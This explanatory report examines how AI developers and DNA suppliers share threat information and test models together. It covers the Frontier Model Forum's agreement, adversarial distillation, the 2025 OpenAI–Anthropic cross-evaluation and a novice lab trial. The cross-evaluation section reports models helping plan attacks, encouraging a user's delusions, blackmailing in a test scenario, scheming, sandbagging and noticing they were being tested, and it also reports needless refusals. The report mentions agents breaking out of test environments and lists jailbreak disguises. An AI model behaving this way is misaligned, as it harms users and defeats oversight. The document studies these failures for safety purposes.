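# Shared test environments and threat information among AI and biotechnology companies

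## What companies would pool, and why they hesitate

Competing companies sometimes warn one another about people who attack them. American banks and utilities have run organisations for this purpose for more than two decades, mostly to deal with computer crime. Some AI and biotechnology companies now warn one another about dangerous uses of their products, and a few have gone on to test those products together.

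AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train advanced general-purpose AI models. DNA suppliers make DNA or RNA to order, or sell machines that do. Each company sees only part of what an attacker is doing, so related events look isolated until someone compares them. For example, one developer might ban an account, another might find a way past its own model's safeguards, and a supplier might receive an order that makes no sense for the customer.

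### Sandboxes and threat information

An evaluation sandbox is a closed computing or laboratory environment for testing a model or tool without affecting anything outside. An AI developer might build a small imitation of a company's network, with fake staff accounts and files, and let a new model try to break in. A DNA supplier might run a copy of its order-checking software on a machine with no link to the factory, then feed it disguised orders to see which get through. A sandbox is shared when several companies use it, as when rival suppliers test their software on the same disguised orders.

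*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines threat information as any information related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker's activities. The main types are technical traces of an attack (such as a suspicious internet address), descriptions of how an attacker behaves, alerts about current weaknesses, longer intelligence reports, and recommended settings for security tools. The manual was written for computer security. For AI and biology, the term also has to include capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

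A common piece of threat information for an AI developer is a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), along with a list of the accounts that used it. For a DNA supplier, it could be the name and delivery address of someone who ordered part of a toxin gene for a laboratory that turned out not to exist.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes sharing from reporting in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sharing is an ongoing exchange in which the parties give and receive information, usually before anything has gone wrong. Reporting is a formal notice that a company sends to an authority after a specific event, generally because a law or an agreement requires it. A near miss that falls below the threshold for reporting may still be well worth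 sharing.

### Where the two industries meet

A model may help someone plan an experiment or design a molecule, but the person still needs physical material, which usually means buying DNA from a supplier or making it on a machine that a supplier sold. The AI developer may see weeks of odd questions and never learn whether they led to anything, while the supplier sees a sequence and an address but not the earlier conversation with the model.

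The suppliers' main defence is screening: checking orders for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and checking customers for legitimacy. NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*, which came out of a project that the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative began in 2018 and 2019, describes a patchy system. Most countries did not require screening at all. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium screened voluntarily, and they held about 80% of the world's commercial capacity on a 2017 figure, which leaves roughly a fifth outside the commitment. They compared orders with lists of known pathogens, a method that could not keep up with research into which sequences cause disease. And in many countries a supplier that did catch a suspicious order had no suitable authority to tell. (In the United States, guidance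 from 2010 pointed suppliers to the FBI.)

Those numbers are old, but the weakness exists whether or not they are exact. A buyer turned away by one supplier can try another, or can place a split order, dividing the purchase among suppliers so that none sees all of it.

### What pooling could achieve

Companies have reason to pool threat information because each sees only part of an attacker's activity. Observations that look unrelated inside one company may match another company's records, and Johnson and colleagues argue that even a single new observation about an attacker can make a whole community safer. For example, an AI developer might ban a user for repeatedly asking about a toxin and treat the ban as a minor incident. If a gene supplier's records show an order for that toxin's gene under the same name a week later, the two records together would warrant a report to the police.

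Attackers also reuse methods that work. Firms in one industry tend to face the same methods, aimed at the same kinds of system, so a warning from the first victim is useful to the next. Once everyone knows a method, the attacker has to spend time and money on a new one. Companies that ignored the warning also benefit a little, because the threat has fewer places to spread from.

A warning has to be specific enough to use. *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service analysis for the US Congress, uses the case of two American retailers to show the harm of too little sharing. The broad outline of a theft of card data from Target was common knowledge, yet Home Depot fell victim to a similar attack through a vendor with compromised security. The case is also evidence against sharing only general information, since press coverage of the first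 attack evidently did not stop the second.

The argument for sharing sandboxes is mostly about money and measurement. It is expensive to build a realistic imitation network or to have specialists write and grade hard biology questions, and rival firms may each pay for nearly the same work. Officials made a similar argument about software repairs in July 2026, when the White House announced a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software weaknesses as AI models became better at finding them. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who wanted companies to stop wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities".

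Separate tests also produce results that nobody can compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model answered 40% of a set of hazardous questions, and another reports 60%. If the questions, graders and time limits differed, an outsider cannot tell which model is more dangerous. A common test, run the same way on each model, would allow that comparison. But every company that relied on it alone would miss the same dangers, so it makes more sense as an addition to a company's own tests than as a replacement.

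The established model for sharing threat information is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange warnings. It goes back to one of the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives*, signed by President Clinton in May 1998. The directive encouraged private companies to design a centre with no regulatory or police role, perhaps borrowing features from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The first ISACs appeared as early as 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*.

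### Why a firm keeps quiet

Setting up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) does not ensure that companies will join it or share information. The Congressional Research Service found that an ISAC for the food industry closed because of a lack of information sharing. In a New York State survey, only 60% of large banking organisations and 25% of small ones were members of the financial ISAC, even though its lowest tier was free.

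In an invented example, five competing AI developers each find one weakness a year that affects all of them. Writing it up for the others costs $40,000 in staff time, because someone has to reproduce the problem, remove customer data and get a lawyer's approval. Each of the four rivals gains $30,000 from reading the write-up. The firm that wrote it gains $10,000, perhaps because a rival replies with a better fix. Each write-up therefore leaves the five firms together $90,000 better off ($130,000 in gains, less the $40,000), but the firm that wrote it is $30,000 worse off.

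The table gives one firm's result for the year, depending on what it does and what the other four do.

| | The other four share | The other four stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shares | +$90,000 | −$30,000 |
| The firm stays silent | +$120,000 | $0 |

A firm that stays silent earns $30,000 more in both columns. If all five managers reason this way, nobody shares, and each firm ends the year with nothing when it could have had $90,000. Economists call it free riding when a firm takes what others contribute and gives nothing back.

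Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, reach the same conclusion with a formal model of two firms, each of which shares anywhere from none to all of its security information. When both share, any given level of protection becomes cheaper, and each firm spends less on security because its partner's work provides some of its protection. Protection can then rise or fall, depending on how easily the partner's spending substitutes for the firm's own. But each firm is tempted to break the agreement and rely on the other's spending, and without some added incentive both invest too little. The model also assumes that a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach, which leaves out a further temptation. In the invented example, if a firm lost ten cents of business for every dollar its rivals gained, the cost of sharing alone would rise from $30,000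 to $42,000.

One remedy is to let only contributors read what the others contribute. The silent firm's $120,000 then drops to zero, and sharing becomes the better choice as long as the others share too. No firm wants to go first, though, because a lone sharer still loses $30,000. Somebody also has to judge whether each contribution is worth anything, or firms will submit trivia to get access.

Companies cannot confidently weigh the costs of sharing against the benefits. The Congressional Research Service estimated that sharing, including the fee for a specialised organisation, probably costs under $100,000, which is small compared with the losses from a serious breach. But the council of the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) told government auditors that the benefits are hard to discern while "the risks and costs of sharing are direct and foreseeable". For example, a manager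 can see the legal bill for sharing information but will probably never hear that it helped a rival avoid an attack.

### Secrets, lawyers and dangerous files

Companies hesitate partly because sharing can reveal secrets. Security logs can expose how a company detects intruders, and an attacker who learns this will change tactics or pick a different target. A shared sandbox could reveal more, because a developer that tests an unreleased model there may show rivals how capable it is and roughly when it will go on sale. Like prices and costs, these facts are competitively sensitive information because they could help rivals coordinate. Anonymous contributions reduce the exposure, but Johnson and colleagues point out that readers have less confidence in an unnamed source and cannot tell whether three matching warnings came from three companies or from one.

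Companies also worry about liability. A company that describes a failure to its peers creates a document that a regulator or a customer's lawyer might later want to read. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties or lawsuits, and that firms will hold back if taking part can itself trigger a duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would benefit from legal protection, but Congress accepted much the same reasoning in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects companies from liability when they voluntarily exchange indicators of computer attacks and defensive measures. Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026, and 35 business associations asked in November for a ten-year renewal, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It is far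 from clear whether "cyber threat indicators" would cover a model's skill with pathogens or a strange DNA order.

Officials have also tried to reassure companies. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and weaknesses, part of which explains what the agency may do with the information it receives. Companies remain reluctant. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that several AI firms disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had broken out of test environments, but often only weeks or months after it happened. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, the president's advisers discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

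Antitrust law also makes companies hesitate, because rivals can use an information exchange as cover for fixing prices or agreeing to slow down. The US Department of Justice has said that it does not regard generally accepted sharing of cybersecurity information as anticompetitive, but firms remained nervous. Except for the clearest offences, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits case by case, so a company's lawyers cannot guarantee in advance how a court will rule.

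The last objection, that the pool could be stolen, is the hardest to address with a better contract. A file that explains how to get a dangerous sequence past screening helps attackers as well as defenders. If thieves gain access to the pool, its members could be worse off than if they had never shared. Software companies live with this risk partly because they can fix a flaw and make the stolen description out of date, but nobody can fix a pathogen in this way. A pool becomes more useful as more companies contribute to it and more people can read it, but a single leak would also do more harm.

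### Five questions for any arrangement

Arrangements for pooling tests or threat information vary a good deal, and the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. What do the companies pool? A list of banned accounts carries different risks from a working jailbreak or a joint laboratory test.
2. Who holds it? It could be one of the companies, an industry body, a government agency, or nobody, if each firm keeps its own data and sends only answers.
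3. Who may see it, and what may they use it for?
4. What law covers it? Protection for reports of computer attacks may not reach biology, and a promise from one agency does not bind every court.
5. Who checks? Someone outside the group needs a way to find out whether members contribute what they promised, whether the material stays where it should, and whether the talk ever strays to prices or release dates.

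## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Six large AI developers exchange threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, under an agreement the Forum announced in March 2025. The agreement covers their models' weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, and the people who attack the models. By April 2026, three of the six were also using the Forum against Chinese rivals that copied their models, which raises the question of how much the exchange protects the public as opposed to the members' business.

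### How the agreement came about

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). They wanted it to identify good safety practice, advance research, and set up trusted ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page.

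Twenty months passed between the Forum's founding and its information-sharing agreement. For about a year, the Forum worked with its members' specialists and lawyers on what rivals could tell one another and what legal protection they would need. In the meantime, it practised on easier cases, using material that members were publishing anyway. It notified researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published threat reports.

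The Frontier Model Forum reported that all its members had signed the agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025. The six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave the same six names to a House subcommittee in June 2026 and said that every member is party to what he called a voluntary side agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

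Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page. The companies that send and receive the warnings therefore also control the intermediary. That probably makes them more willing to trust it with secrets, but it also means that the Forum's accounts of its own success come from an interested party.

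### What the members may share

The agreement is deliberately limited to dangers to national security or public safety that are unique to the most advanced models. It does not cover, for example, a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. Each piece of information shared must fit one of three categories.

**Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images designed to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data).

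**Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members may share the names of possible attackers, the routes they use, and the technical traces they leave. The definition covers only attacks on models. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get help with a toxin has manipulated the model, but someone who asks plainly about the toxin and leaves after a refusal arguably has not. It is unclear whether a member could share the second person's name, although a DNA supplier would want to know about both people.

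The Forum's examples of **capabilities of concern** include helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and model autonomy, roughly a model's ability to act without a person directing it. This category is the most awkward commercially, because a warning about an unreleased model may also be competitively sensitive. The Forum has said its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but it does not explain in its public descriptions how a member should word such a warning.

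### Following one jailbreak

A researcher at one member company might find a wording that gets the company's model to answer questions it should refuse about a dangerous virus.

Her company first decides whether to tell anyone. The agreement is voluntary, and nothing in the Forum's public documents obliges a member to share a particular finding. If the company chooses to share the jailbreak, which clearly counts as a vulnerability, it can send the wording as well as a description, since the Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions sharing "artifacts" related to jailbreaks. The company shares the material under legal and technical arrangements that the Forum calls secure and confidential.

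The Forum tries to send information to the teams that build defences against the risk in question. Those teams would presumably try the wording on their own models. If it worked, they could write training examples that teach a model to refuse it, add it to their safety tests, and monitor for users who try it.

All of this is allowed. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine purposes for which a recipient may use shared information:

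- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems

Most of the entries restate that the purpose must be safety or security. For instance, a recipient could not properly use a rival's jailbreak in a sales pitch.

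The limits are less firm than the list suggests, because the Forum has published them only in outline and some are broad. For example, a company could use a set of difficult biology questions with expert answers to test whether a model is dangerous, but it could also train a model on them to make it better at biology. The published rules would forbid the training unless it served safety, but an outsider cannot tell which use took place.

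The Forum has not publicly explained whether all five recipients get an item at the same time, whether the sender's name stays attached to it, or whether the Forum's own staff read it. It has also not stated a deadline for sharing. The May brief describes sharing as "ongoing", which would fit a warning sent the same afternoon or three months later, and that difference matters a great deal for a working jailbreak.

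The documents also mention no penalty for a member that misuses what it receives or contributes nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires firms to take part in workshops and activities and to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years, but it does not require them to send in threat information. A firm could therefore meet the published conditions by reading every warning and contributing none, which is the free riding that economists would predict. The six companies may well have private rules against this, or they may shame a silent member into contributing, since everyone in such a small group would notice.

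### What they have exchanged so far

The progress update of February 2026 is the fullest account of results. In it, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The mention of repositories suggests that firms have shared whole collections of attacks, not just occasional warnings.

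The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come from an honest researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models handle them. It has a separate line of work on biology testing. In May, the Forum said the shared information had led to concrete safety improvements across its member firms.

These claims are plausible, but the Forum gave little evidence for them. It did not say how many items were shared or how many firms contributed, and it gave no example of a company fixing a weakness because another had found it. Its examples are all vulnerabilities or defences. None is a warning about a capability of concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has ever told its rivals about a dangerous ability before telling the public.

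There is a decent argument against publishing a simple count. Meserole told the House subcommittee that these channels should favour meaningful information over volume, and a firm that wanted a good score could easily submit hundreds of trivial jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks are also too dangerous to describe. But the Forum could report how many of its six members contributed, or how long a typical warning took to arrive, without helping attackers or rewarding trivial submissions.

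### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May brief distinguishes between information sharing, reporting and incident response. Reporting means telling the authorities that something has gone wrong, which companies do not do by sharing information under an agreement. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

If a member company discovers an intruder copying files from one of its unreleased models, its incident response is to shut the intruder out and work out what was copied, perhaps with hired investigators. Incident reporting is any formal notice the company owes the government. The company may also describe the intruder's methods to the other five members so that they can look for the same traces in their own systems. Only this last step goes through the Forum, which told a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in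 mandatory incident reporting.

The Forum wants information-sharing kept separate from mandatory reporting, partly so that a duty to report does not discourage firms from sharing. The brief also warns that deadlines produce unreliable early reports if they assume a company already understands what went wrong. But keeping the two separate means that five competitors could know about a serious incident while no official does. Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the American government, according to Meserole, including one to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but each developer also decides what to share through those.

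### The campaign against copying

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, usually to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is called adversarial distillation when someone covertly does this to another company's model, often in breach of the terms of use.

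The Bloomberg story *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, published by Hindustan Times in April 2026, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, said the three companies had announced the plan, although only OpenAI spoke on the record in the Bloomberg story.

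Sharing information suits this problem well because the copying is spread over so many accounts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo on how the American government should respond, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce. About 20,000 of the accounts belonged to one network run by a reseller, a business that sells access to people who could not get it themselves. Anthropic attributed the copying to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

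A reseller like this can open accounts with several American developers at once. If Anthropic closes a few thousand accounts and passes on the internet addresses behind them, OpenAI and Google can search for the same addresses among their own customers. This ought to slow the copying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can collect. They also depend on computing power, which the exchange does not limit.

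#### The public-safety reading

The Forum argues that copying a model transfers its abilities but not its safeguards. An American developer may spend months training a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. A second model that learns coding or chemistry from the first model's answers can gain much of its skill but little or none of its tendency to refuse such requests.

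Meserole described two ways adversarial distillation could hurt the public. A foreign government could use the copied abilities to speed up its own AI programme and attack American targets. A developer could also release the student model openly, letting anyone run it on their own machines without a company monitoring its use. He said efforts to protect American infrastructure will fail unless someone also deals with adversarial distillation.

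The evidence that distillation causes harm is weaker than the argument that it does. Meserole's testimony cites a report that attackers have used DeepSeek's models in cyberattacks. This shows that the models are useful to attackers, but not that distillation made them useful. IAPS notes some disagreement about how serious the threat is, because a teacher model's outputs do not always improve a student model and may not help with other important training methods. When the three American companies began working together, they had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

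#### The commercial reading

Anyone who buys AI will see the same facts differently. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the collaboration as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against rivals that were reducing their pricing power. The American firms have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, hoping that customers will pay for access to closed models. Chinese developers give away models that cost less to run, and firms such as Pinterest and Airbnb have tried them to save money. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg.

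If the exchange works, some of those customers could have fewer cheap alternatives. Whether copying is proper also depends a good deal on terms of use, which the companies write themselves. A start-up might break those terms by training a customer-service model on a rival's outputs, even if the model were harmless and had excellent safeguards.

#### Which is it?

Information sharing under the agreement very likely serves both safety and business interests. A shared list of addresses from a reseller's network protects profits and safeguards at the same time, and the two purposes can't be separated. The companies' motives are probably mixed as well, since a firm can sincerely fear that a copy of its model will lack safeguards and also fear that the copy will undercut its prices.

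The agreement's published limits require a safety or security purpose, which offers a way to judge individual items. Covert mass access through fake accounts fits the "threats" category reasonably well. Figures on how much revenue each firm has lost to DeepSeek would not fit any category, and neither would a discussion of how to respond on price. The public documents do not settle whether members may share the harmless start-up's name with each other. Doing so would protect a company's terms of use without making anyone safer.

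The companies seem to be holding back for legal reasons. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, sharing on distillation was still limited in April because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. FDD points out that fighting distillation may involve exchanging a lot of user data. It adds that official guidance from 2014 is generally favorable to sharing computer security information but does not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Meserole asked for clearer guidance in June, and a bill in Congress would go further by writing an exemption into antitrust law.

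### Who is left out

The Frontier Model Forum has no published rule against biotechnology companies, but its membership criteria exclude them in practice. Members must show that they can develop frontier AI models or deploy them at scale, so a DNA supplier almost certainly cannot join. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose one that outperforms every model in wide use for the past 12 months or more. An AI developer can therefore qualify without having the best current model, but a biotechnology firm with an excellent protein-design model would not qualify, because that model is specialised.

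The Forum may start sharing information with non-members before it opens its membership more widely. In February 2026 it said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is not a member, would be an obvious candidate. In May the Forum said it was also exploring what it could share with governments. Neither plan mentioned DNA suppliers. As of September 2026, the Forum's list of publications showed no sign that a trial with outsiders had begun.

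Non-members don't receive the collections of jailbreaks, the attackers' names and addresses, or any early warning about what a new model can do. This could be serious for smaller AI developers, because those with only a handful of security staff are less likely to discover an attack method by themselves. IAPS calls the current sharing on distillation ad hoc and argues that smaller model providers and cloud companies lack the expertise to defend themselves. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a permanent scheme that these companies could join. The government has its own plan for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI.

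The Forum defends keeping the group small on the grounds that people share more when they trust the readers and when everything they receive is relevant to their work. A smaller group also means fewer places from which a dangerous file could leak. The Forum has said it wants to give a wider group some tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish. This might eventually give outsiders part of the benefit without the raw information.

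For biology, though, the Forum's narrow membership leaves the original gap open. If one member bans a user who keeps asking about a toxin, the other five can block the same person, but DNA suppliers get no warning, and none of the nine permitted uses allows members to pass it on to them. The company that issued the ban could still warn a supplier about the user, since the Forum's published rules cover only information that members receive from one another, but it would have to guess which supplier to contact.

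## Joint tests: the OpenAI and Anthropic exercise and a laboratory trial with novices

Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, companies tell one another what they have found. In the summer of 2025, some also took part in joint tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. That summer, a non-profit laboratory called Active Site also recruited 153 novices and measured whether models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped them with the laboratory skills used to make a virus.

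### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which took place in June and early July. Anthropic published it on 27 August, the same day that OpenAI (2025) published its half. Each company mostly used tests it had already built for its own models, with few changes.

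Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it considered a fair sample of OpenAI's most widely used models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The Claude models can run with reasoning on or off.

The testers used each company's public API, the connection through which outside programmers build products on a model, rather than a copy of the model itself. Each company relaxed some of its API's safety filters, which are separate from the model and check its inputs and outputs, because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models without part of their usual protection, and ChatGPT's filters might well have blocked a request that GPT-4.1 answered during a test.

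OpenAI had somewhat more access to Claude's reasoning than Anthropic had to that of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted passages from it, whereas Bowman and colleagues had to leave out every test that depended on a model's private reasoning. They also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the API their tools supported best.

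### What the two companies found

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an AI auditor, a version of Claude that invented situations, played a user and talked to the model under test. The researchers gave it about 250 starting ideas. Each misuse score is an average over roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude graded the conversations, usually without being told which model was under test.

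Bowman and colleagues did not find any model egregiously misaligned, but they saw worrying behaviour from all of them. The models differed most in how they responded to attempts at misuse. When the opening instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making drugs and shopping for nuclear materials, usually after no more than a plain request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but took more persuading, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious.

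Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user or praise for them, was more evenly spread across the models, although o3 showed the least. In the worst conversations, a model first suggested that a user with apparent delusions seek help, then began encouraging the delusions a few turns later. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often.

OpenAI instead tested whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it invents facts, and whether it schemes. Scheming here includes lying about a task, deliberately doing badly on a test, and meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose.

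The table gives some of the more concrete results from both companies.

| Test | Tester | Result | Limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | Too easy to separate the best models |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 refused far less but made more errors | Models do very well on these questions when they can browse |
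| Scheming in 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies | Designed against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Bowman and colleagues | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | Claude did the grading |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Bowman and colleagues | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% | Both models needed a modified scenario |

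The refusal figure can be misleading on its own, because a model that refuses 70% of questions rarely invents a fact but is also not very useful. On one of OpenAI's two factual tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more mistakes. On the other, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. Which model is safer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

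Another weakness of the scheming scores is that both o3 and Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, its score is weak evidence of how it would behave with a real customer.

### Why the scores don't make a league table

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and the way the tests were run supports that warning. Anthropic had built its main testing software for Claude. The software passed instructions for tools (such as a simulated email program) as ordinary text, although OpenAI's API has its own mechanism for this. As a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations, often writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Some apparently good behaviour, such as not leaking documents by email, may therefore have been a failure to use the tools.

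Another Anthropic test asked models to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Claude models succeeded at the hidden task considerably more often. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this gap, which could make Claude look more dangerous, to how well each model could use their imperfect software.

OpenAI's tests were biased in Claude's favour. In one, human testers had searched for conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. The Claude models did very well, but nobody had searched as hard for Claude's weak points. Anthropic's blackmail scenario was biased against Claude, because its designers had Claude's known faults in mind.

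The grading also introduced errors. For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it or asking how people did something "in the past". An automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark tactful redirections as failures and blunt refusals as successes.

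OpenAI usually ran Claude with reasoning on, while Anthropic's auditor tested it with reasoning off. When Anthropic tried a second auditing program that used mostly short exchanges, o3 lost the advantage it had shown over the Claude 4 models in many of the other tests. Small differences between the better models therefore look unreliable, but the broad findings, such as the tendency of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to help with misuse, look solid because they appeared under several methods.

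### Why only public models, and whether it happened again

Customers could already use every model in the exercise. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after Anthropic finished testing, so the exercise did not include the model that mattered most when the results came out.

Neither company gave a reason in its report. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared regulators' scrutiny, but this is his conjecture. Commercial secrecy could also explain it, since a test of GPT-5 in June would have shown Anthropic how good the model was and that its release was close. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, could perhaps have hidden some of this, but the tester would still have seen the model's answers.

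Leaving out unreleased models made the exercise much less useful, because a rival's findings help most while a developer can still delay a release or change the model. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the tested models had been in public use for a while, which made further major surprises unlikely. But this also meant there was less for a joint test to find in them than in unreleased models.

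Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI wrote about making future rounds easier, but neither set a date for a second round. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to be only a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. In March 2026, Felstead's only example of developers testing each other's models was still the 2025 exercise.

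### A trial in a real laboratory

The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise took place entirely on computers, so it did not test whether someone with a model's help can do the physical work, which is the step in biology that worries people most.

Models had scored alarmingly well on written tests. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives later figures for the same kind of test. Experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices with models scored only about half as high as the latest models did alone, so a model's own score is a poor guide to what a person can do with it.

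*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this by randomly assigning 77 people to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

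The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured small volumes of liquid, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured a quantity of RNA. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block hazardous questions, were off. Participants could switch freely between the three companies' models. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the final few days.

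### What the numbers can show

The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

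This result does not show that models are useless or that they hold people back. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the comparison. Two more finishers in the model group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

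The team chose the number of participants on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, but far fewer did. Specialists and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. At the completion rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

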